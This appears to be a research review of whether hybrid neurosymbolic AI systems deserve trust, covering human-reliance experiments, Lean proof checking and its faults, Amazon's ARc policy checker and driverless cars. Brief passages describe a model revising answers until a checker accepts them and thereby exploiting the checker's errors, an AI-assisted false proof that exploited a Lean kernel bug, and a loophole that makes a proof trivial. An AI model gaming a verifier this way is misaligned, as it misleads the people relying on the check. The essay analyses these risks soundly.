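People rely appropriately on a system if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Many experiments test this by letting people answer a question, showing them the AI's answer, and then letting them change their own. Schemmer and colleagues proposed scoring right and wrong advice separately, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report. The two scores are:

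use of right advice = share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

self-reliance = share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person alone is right in 70, and both are right in 60. The AI can then correct the person in 20 cases and mislead them in 10. If the person accepts 10 of the 20 corrections and rejects the wrong advice in 8 of the 10 misleading cases, they get 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 cases right. Now suppose an explanation makes the person more willing to agree, so that they accept 15 of the corrections but reject the wrong advice in only 4 cases. They then get 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right. The person relies on the AI much more than before, but their decisions are hardly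 any better. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would get 90 right.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who could question an AI about its advice in conversation. Those who trusted the AI more followed its correct advice more often, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often when it was wrong.

Stated trust (what people report in a questionnaire), understanding of the system, the ability to predict it, and the quality of the joint decision are therefore four separate outcomes. For example, a passenger in the stopping car might say that they trust it and correctly explain that it stopped for a red light, but might not foresee that it will miss a pedestrian in the dark, and might brake too late when it does.

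### Rules compared with other explanations

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of rules as explanations. Several of the researchers worked at TNO, where the 2021 claim about hybrid systems also originated. The team asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose with advice from a program. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A third group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had proved correct.

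Van der Waa and colleagues expected the rules to improve understanding and decisions, but to be too factual to persuade anyone. The rules improved understanding slightly, in that people could more accurately identify the factor that had determined the advice. But neither rules nor examples taught people to predict the program's advice in new situations, and neither led to better doses than no explanation. Both also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

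The researchers suggest that both kinds of explanation covered only the details of a single decision and left out the underlying reasons. Clancey made the same complaint about MYCIN. The participants had no experience of diabetes, so they could not easily supply the reasons themselves, though a patient might.

The length of a rule may matter too. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations with too many factors led people to rely too much on the system, and explanations with too few led them to rely too much on themselves.

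*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, isolated the effect of seeing inside a model. In experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with help from models that gave identical predictions. The models used either a few features of the apartment or many, and only some participants saw the formula. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The models were simple learned formulas, not hybrids, but the result is a reason to doubt that a visible calculation will help users catch errors.

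Two other studies suggest that rules have no special advantage over other forms of explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, charts and text as explanations of a program that searches for good settings. All three raised trust scores compared with no explanation, and the study's conclusion is that the format did not matter. Rules produced significant increases on five of six parts of the questionnaire, charts on three and text on one. These counts don't necessarily contradict the conclusion, because an effect can be significant in one group and just short of significance in another when the two hardly differ. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin (2024) compared feature-based and example-based explanations in a study of 274 people. The effect of each style on reliance varied with people's own performance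 and the difficulty of the task.

A rule can also change people's behaviour without improving it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have changed an AI's output. Some explanations gave a single alternative value, and others gave a range, which resembles a rule with thresholds. Only the ranges significantly increased how often people relied on the AI, compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features from the participants, because all the groups then usually relied on the AI. More reliance helps only when the AI is right and the person would otherwise have been wrong, so this result alone does not show that ranges led to better decisions.

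### Explanations and stated trust

The largest collection of evidence concerns stated trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in the abstract and weak in the text, and it is weak by the scale they use. A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

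The correlation also varies widely around the average. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could be close to 0 in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others. They do not report separate results for rules or other symbolic explanations, although 25 of the studies used models that people can interpret directly.

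Even the weak correlation should be treated with caution. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people who like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. Atf and Lewis also write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they list 30 of the 90 as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Moreover, trust is not always the right aim. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that an interpretable model may lead people to distrust it, which is useful if the distrust is warranted.

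Experiments can raise stated trust quite easily. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts explaining an AI's output, with or without a language model's written explanation of the charts. The written explanation raised their ratings of their own understanding by an estimated 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26, and the two increases went together. But people can feel that they understand a system without being able to say when it will fail, and a fluent text may well give them that feeling even if it is inaccurate. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones, as long as they saw only one of the two.

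### People working with hybrid systems

Joint decisions are a harder test than questionnaires, because a person and an AI together often do worse than one of them would alone. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* summarises an analysis of 370 experimental results by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which the pair did worse on average than the better partner alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI alone was better than the person alone. In health care, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found in 52 studies that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams beat both partners less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other.

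Few experiments of this kind involve hybrid neurosymbolic systems. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* calls their use in such settings "quite limited" and describes five systems. One combines a language model, a knowledge graph and human corrections to plan household tasks, and succeeded more often than the language model alone. Because only the hybrid received human corrections, the comparison cannot show what the knowledge graph contributed.

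*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence about explanations. It describes a robot that opens medicine bottles using a neural network, which predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper, and a symbolic planner, which has a grammar of possible sequences, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull. The robot learned both from 64 human demonstrations. A third component combined their predictions, and the combination performed much better than either module alone.

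The researchers then showed the robot at work to 150 people, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Cosmos lists five groups. One saw no explanation, and the other four each saw one of the planner's steps, the forces on the gripper, the output of the component that combines the two, or a written summary. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. They also watched new attempts without explanations and predicted what the robot would do.

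Detailed real-time displays of the robot's decisions increased trust more than the written summary. This supports giving people traces they can follow, but the displays and the summary differed in timing and detail as well as form. Edmonds and colleagues also found that the explanations that increased trust most did not necessarily come from the modules that contributed most to the robot's success. A designer who kept the modules whose explanations increased trust most could therefore end up with a worse robot. The study had no purely learned robot for comparison.

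The best test of joint decisions with a hybrid system comes from cancer research. To find patients for a clinical trial, staff read medical records and check each patient against a list of criteria. In the system that Ravi Parikh and colleagues tested, language models extract facts such as cancer stage from the records, and the system arranges them under the trial's criteria for a person to check. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* reports that two research coordinators reviewed 356 records of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, with each record randomly assigned to be reviewed with or without the AI's help.

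The coordinators were right about 76.1% of the time with the AI, compared with 71.5% without it. The AI alone was less accurate than the coordinators alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. This is a better result than most human-AI teams achieve. Mendel.ai funded the study but, according to the institute, had no role in the design or analysis.

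The average gain includes cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that the AI raised accuracy on biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour, from 81% to 91%, but lowered it on performance status, a score for how well patients manage daily life. Coordinators who used the AI did worse than those who did not when it was badly wrong. If they doubted it when it was right, the team did worse than the AI would have done alone.

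The trial does not show that the system's symbolic part caused the gain. It did not compare the system with a language model that offered the same help without the structured criteria, and a plain list of relevant passages might have worked as well. Only two coordinators took part, so the result could also depend on how those two people work. But the trial measured decisions on real records rather than opinions about a system, which few other studies of hybrids have done.

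### Persuasive and checkable explanations

Critics mainly object that explanations increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not judge its content. It cites a study in which people dealt best with an AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

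Palod and colleagues tested the objection on language models. They gave high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The five groups had 25 people each. The table shows the results in percent.

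| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| A summary of that text | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increase misplaced trust, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. By their own measure, in the last column, people misplaced their trust most often when they saw no explanation. The reasoning text made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, and people who saw it judged as many answers correctly overall as people who saw arguments on both sides.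 One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than 4 percentage points. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points.

The AI's accuracy also affects which explanation is best. Persuasion looks dangerous when the AI is wrong half of the time. If an AI were right 95% of the time, and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did with the less accurate AI, one-sided arguments would raise the share of correct judgments from about 60% to 72%, even though people would still accept a few more of the wrong answers.

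The same experiment gives stronger evidence against asking users which explanations they find helpful. People rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. They rated the actual reasoning text as helpful in 56.5% of cases. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly.

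Defenders of symbolic explanations can reply that a cited rule or a proof gives people something to check, whereas these texts only encourage them to agree. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* argues that users who can inspect the reasoning can better decide whether to accept a recommendation, which would reduce both excessive trust and excessive doubt. Marra and colleagues likewise value explanations for helping people understand when reliance is justified, and add that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because clause 12 excludes damage by pets and the customer's letter mentions a dog. The customer can check that explanation by looking up the clause and rereading the letter, but couldn't check a polite paragraph about careful consideration.

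An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Palod and colleagues summarise, supports this distinction. Participants saw a language model's answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. The system had no symbolic module, so the benefit came from giving people something to check, which a purely learned system can also do.

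The effort needed to check an explanation also affects how much it helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, marking the suggested route on it made people less likely to accept wrong advice, because following a marked route takes far less work than finding one. This benefit shrank as the explanation became harder to use. A short proof that cites a few rules could help in the same way, but a proof of several hundred steps probably would not, unless a program checked it for the reader.

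People also need enough knowledge to do the checking. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation. Those who could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 59% with the model's reasoning text.

Checking the cited rule is also not enough if the error lies elsewhere. The insurance customer can confirm that clause 12 exists, but may not know that clause 30 restores cover for guide dogs. In the cancer trial, the coordinators had the patient's record and could check every fact the AI had extracted, but they still accepted some of its worst mistakes. They took about 37 minutes per record with or without the AI. Parikh's explanation is that, with the AI, they spent the time checking its work instead of searching for information.

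## Systems in use: proof checkers, policy checkers and driverless cars

Some hybrid systems are already in use. Mathematicians run proof checkers on theorems that AI has found, companies run policy checkers on their chatbots' answers, and driverless taxis carry passengers. These systems' records come from real conditions, which is an advantage over benchmarks. But an operator normally runs only one version of a system, with every module in place, so its record seldom shows what the symbolic module or the division into modules contributed.

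### How a kernel replaces trust in the model

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If it wrote 2mn instead, the kernel would reject the proof. A model's mistakes therefore only waste time. The argument from separate modules usually needs a specification for the learned module and a way to check the module against it, but here it needs neither.

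AlphaProof uses the kernel during training as well as to check its final proofs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million written problems into Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trial and error as it tried to prove them. When it meets a hard problem, it trains again on variants of that problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three problems, including the hardest one. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation there would have led to a correct proof of the wrong theorem, whereas mistranslated training problems are still usable as practice.

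OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a set of results produced in a different order. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, followed a similar order. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. In such cases the kernel gives people a reason to believe the result, but it does not explain how the model could find it.

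Proof checkers also support other results from late 2026. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) discusses OpenAI's disproof of the claim that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean verified the disproof. In December, Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents guided by a mathematician to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a computer checked the main theorems. Readers need to trust the kernel and the formal statement of each theorem, but not the models behind these results.

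### Proofs of the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal version that is easier than the intended problem is worse, because a model can then produce a valid proof and everyone may believe that the original problem is solved.

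Sometimes the Lean code does not state the result readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those (13%), according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

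Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. This is only weak evidence that formal checking removes mistakes. About 45% of the papers had Lean code, so if withdrawals were random and independent, all three withdrawn papers would lack it about 17% of the time. OpenAI may also have formalised the easier arguments first.

A collection started at Google DeepMind shows how common wrong formal statements are. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection's 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations, which are formal statements that do not faithfully express the intended problem. Most arose in translation into Lean, but in some cases the written problem was itself incomplete. Repeated attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led to a more precise version of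 the original question.

AI provers help find these errors. The project regularly runs AlphaProof on its statements, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faults in the statements. Contributors also add simple test theorems that should hold if a definition is right. Both checks can still miss a fault if the problem remains hard and the simple tests remain true.

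Agreeing on a formal statement before anyone has a proof gives further protection, because nobody can then adjust the statement to suit the proof. The formal statement came first for both the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI changed only technical details of the existing statement.

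*h1* (2026), which audited statements from the same collection, describes a loophole in problems that require an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number with a certain property. If the solver is allowed to define the answer, it can define it as "the smallest number with that property". The theorem then reduces to the claim that the number equals itself, and the kernel will accept the proof.

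For some theorems, checking the formal statement is a large project. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

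A proof checker may also verify only part of what the accompanying papers state. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many, which needs separate checking.

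### Faults in the kernel

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was made with AI assistance and exploited a programming error in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Another user reduced the trick to a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of that report.

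The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda made the check that the kernel left out, but it had an unrelated error, and the proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. Agreement between two checkers is much weaker evidence when a person or model searches for a proof that exploits errors in both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the kernel because its code for these definitions was modelled on the kernel's.

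In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical of independent checkers. He develops a rival proof assistant, Isabelle, and knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in security, had found more errors in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the errors came from a deliberate search, not from proofs people had relied on.

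Lean's developers have since added checkers that have themselves been verified. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which Breitner created and mathematicians then used to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem guarantees that con-leche never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain errors, as *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges, so the developers added a version in another programming language. The arrangement is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the theorem about con-leche, but a false result would now have to get past several quite different programs.

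Anyone can in principle check a Lean proof, but some proofs are becoming so large that few people have the equipment. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. According to the Xena post, its writer could check that the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of rechecking proofs with separate kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

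### Certainty without an explanation

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not necessarily why, or how anyone could have thought of it. Chiatti and colleagues observe that AlphaProof's output can be verified, but its choice of steps remains opaque. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen similarly complained that an OpenAI paper in his field spent many words on routine preparation and introduced its central idea without comment. There was a Lean proof, he wrote, but it "doesn't give me any understanding."

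The paper that people read may also differ from the proof that the kernel checked. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a language model a wrong argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval was therefore not evidence that the original argument was correct.

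Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five because it proves the bound differently. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the main theorem stands either way. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the sharper bound has to check the written argument. Like a justification that a reasoner builds after a network has decided, the paper can be sensible without reporting the reasoning that Lean checked.

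### Checking a chatbot against a written policy

Company policies are much harder to formalise than theorems. Since August 2025 Amazon Web Services has sold Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which test a chatbot's answers against a written policy such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describes two stages. First, language models translate the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect, test and correct. Then language models translate each answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

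Their example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the price with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but the discount is then at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

Without credits the chatbot is right:

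(37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75

With $15 of credits, which cost $9, the price is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, of which $23.125 remains to be paid in cash:

(9 + 23.125) × 1.1 ≈ $35.34

The visitor can therefore get in. ARc reports that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it, and shows one case where the answer is true and one where it is false. Two language models from 2025 classified the same answer as valid. A customer service agent could check ARc's counterexample with a calculator, which makes it a much better explanation than a verdict alone.

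The verdict depends on the translations, so ARc has three language models translate each answer. By default, it gives a verdict only if the solver confirms that all three versions have the same meaning. This detects a mistake by a single model but not a misreading that all three share.

The Amazon team tested ARc on questions about public documents. They altered some of the correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the claim, and ran each of the 563 cases three times. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies. The table is based on the published counts, and the last column is calculated from them.

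| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 of 1,131 (32.4%) | 30 of 558 (5.4%) | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 49 of 558 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

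An and colleagues emphasise a soundness of 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, and 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. By this definition, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards caution and also report recall, the share of correct answers approved. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, ARc approved about one in seven correct responses.

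Most of ARc's lead in soundness comes from how rarely it approves anything. Randomly discarding 73% of the approvals from the single judge with extended reasoning would leave as many correct approvals as ARc makes and about 13 wrong ones, for a soundness of 99.2%. ARc makes 10 wrong approvals, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that the solver makes approvals more reliable, although the solver does make them easier to check.

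How far a user can rely on an approval also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. About a third of the test answers were wrong. If a chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time and ARc's rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of ARc's approvals would be mistaken. The real rates could well differ, since the test answers were altered mechanically and may not resemble a chatbot's own mistakes. The test set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

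Low recall matters less if the system can use a refusal to improve the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with ARc's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But ARc also decided which answers to approve, and a model that revises an answer until a checker accepts it can end up exploiting the checker's errors. On the benchmark, the published scores imply that a panel of language models rejected about four in ten of the revised answers that ARc had approved. The panel also rejects many correct answers, so this does not show whether ARc or the panel was right. ARc did better than the panel on 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. It approved an answer to one of them, while the panel, when used as the checker, approved answers to nine.

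The best support for readable rules comes from a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, in which people spent several hours correcting the translated rules. After the corrections, ARc approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from 2. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate at which ARc approves wrong answers could still be as high as about 15%. People had also used most of the test cases while making the corrections.

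ARc had helped them find the faults. One rule denied a refund to anyone who did not travel when their flight operated, and another granted one to anyone denied boarding. When an answer concerned a passenger covered by both rules, ARc reported a contradiction and identified the two rules. Other problems lay in the policy itself. It states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours, but not whether this includes those who took the flight anyway, and a solver cannot determine which the airline meant.

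An and colleagues mention customers in education, finance and logistics, but their evidence about accuracy comes from benchmarks and case studies, not customers' conversations. Even a log of real complaints would mix the effects of the chatbot, the translations, the solver and the care each company took with its rules.

### A checker for expert reports

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) studies a checker in daily professional work. The system, HAIMEDA, helps a court-certified expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Before a language model writes a section, logical rules check that the necessary information is there. For example, a damage description can be based on either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category, an account of the damage and the party involved. Afterwards, the system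 uses fixed patterns to check dates and identifiers in the text against the source, and compares whole sentences by similarity of meaning.

In 100 test runs for each component, the rules found every missing requirement, the patterns detected 83% of invented values, and the sentence comparison detected 72% of invented statements. Comparing two serial numbers is exact, so the patterns presumably failed to recognise the other 17% of invented values in the text.

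HAIMEDA cut the time per report by 30% in a comparison of three reports written with it and three without. Writing time halved, but the final review took twice as long. The expert may have been correcting more errors or reading more carefully, but the timings don't show which. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test the system with single components removed, so the saving can be attributed only to the whole system, including a language model trained on 899 earlier reports.

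### Driverless cars

Companies disagree about how far to divide a driverless car into modules. A classical design has separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia instead trained a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. They argued that engineers choose intermediate results such as lane markings because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving. The British company Wayve made a similar case for learned driving in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021).

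Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, puts explicit rules around its learned modules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defined the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at a. The rear car then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b₂. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. With b₁ = 2, as on a slippery road, it is about 96 metres. The rule works as a shield and, like other shields, depends on perception and on correct assumptions about the road.

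Most current driverless cars combine modular and end-to-end design. Nvidia now offers carmakers an end-to-end model that runs alongside a conventional safety system. Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States, describes its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its learned components pass vectors of numbers to each other, and engineers can train them together. The components also produce a structured description of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Because Waymo's design is mixed, its record can't show whether a purely modular car is more trustworthy than an end-to-end one.

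That record is good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote staff, and are never drunk or tired. Any of these could account for much of the difference, and the software changed over those miles.

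In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It says there were no injuries or collisions, so these failures would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A distance rule like Mobileye's would not have prevented them, because a car can keep a safe distance from other vehicles and still be on a closed road.

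From the outside, the same mistake could have several causes. The network may have missed the cones, the structured description may have had no way to represent a closure, or the planner may have given too much weight to the map. Waymo's engineers can look for the cause in the values recorded at the interfaces. Even if the engineers found it quickly, outsiders would not know whether an end-to-end car would have made the same mistake.

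Separating these effects requires a test with one component removed. Grosvenor and colleagues ran such a test on GURU's automated airflow simulations. The symbolic layer accounted for 13 percentage points of the simulations' score for capturing the thin layer of air along an aircraft's surface. A robotaxi company could not responsibly switch off its safety check in traffic, but it could replay recorded journeys in simulation with and without the check, and publish how many collisions the check prevented and how often it stopped the car unnecessarily.

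## What surveys of the research literature show

Systematic reviews can help show how often researchers have tested the claim that hybrid systems are more trustworthy. In a systematic review, researchers search for papers using a stated method, include or exclude them by fixed rules, and sort them into categories, a step called coding.

Four reviews are most relevant to the claim. *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2024) surveys neurosymbolic research in general. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024) grades systems by how explainable their designs are. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel--Delétie and Sarker) looks for work that aims at trustworthiness. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews research that uses symbols to explain or constrain neural networks.

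| Review | Period | Search | Main rules for inclusion | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colelough and Regli | 2020–2024 | Five databases | Peer review, relevance, public code | 158 |
| Zhang and Sheng | 2013 to February 2024 | Google Scholar and ResearchGate | Neurosymbolic method | 191 |
| Michel--Delétie and Sarker | 2021–2022 | Leading AI conferences | Symbols play an active part, and trustworthiness is a central aim | 54 |
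| Stan and colleagues | January 2017 to June 2025 | Four databases | Leading journals and conferences, and symbols that explain or constrain a deep network | 273 |

Some papers appear in more than one review, so adding up the totals would count them twice.

### How much of the research is about trust

Colelough and Regli searched for "neurosymbolic" together with each of five research areas and got 1,428 results. They removed 641 duplicates and rejected another 395 papers after reading titles and abstracts, which left 392. Of these, 167 met the requirement for public code. The review's abstract reports this number, but they removed nine more papers after a closer reading. They classified 44 of the remaining 158 (28%) as work on explainability and trustworthiness, compared with 99 (63%) on learning and inference. A paper could belong to several areas.

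The 28% depends heavily on the method for selecting and labeling papers. Only 99 of the 1,428 search results, or 7%, came from the search for explainability and trustworthiness. The share is four times as high among the final papers, probably because papers found through the other searches could also get this label. The requirement for code may also have changed the mix of topics.

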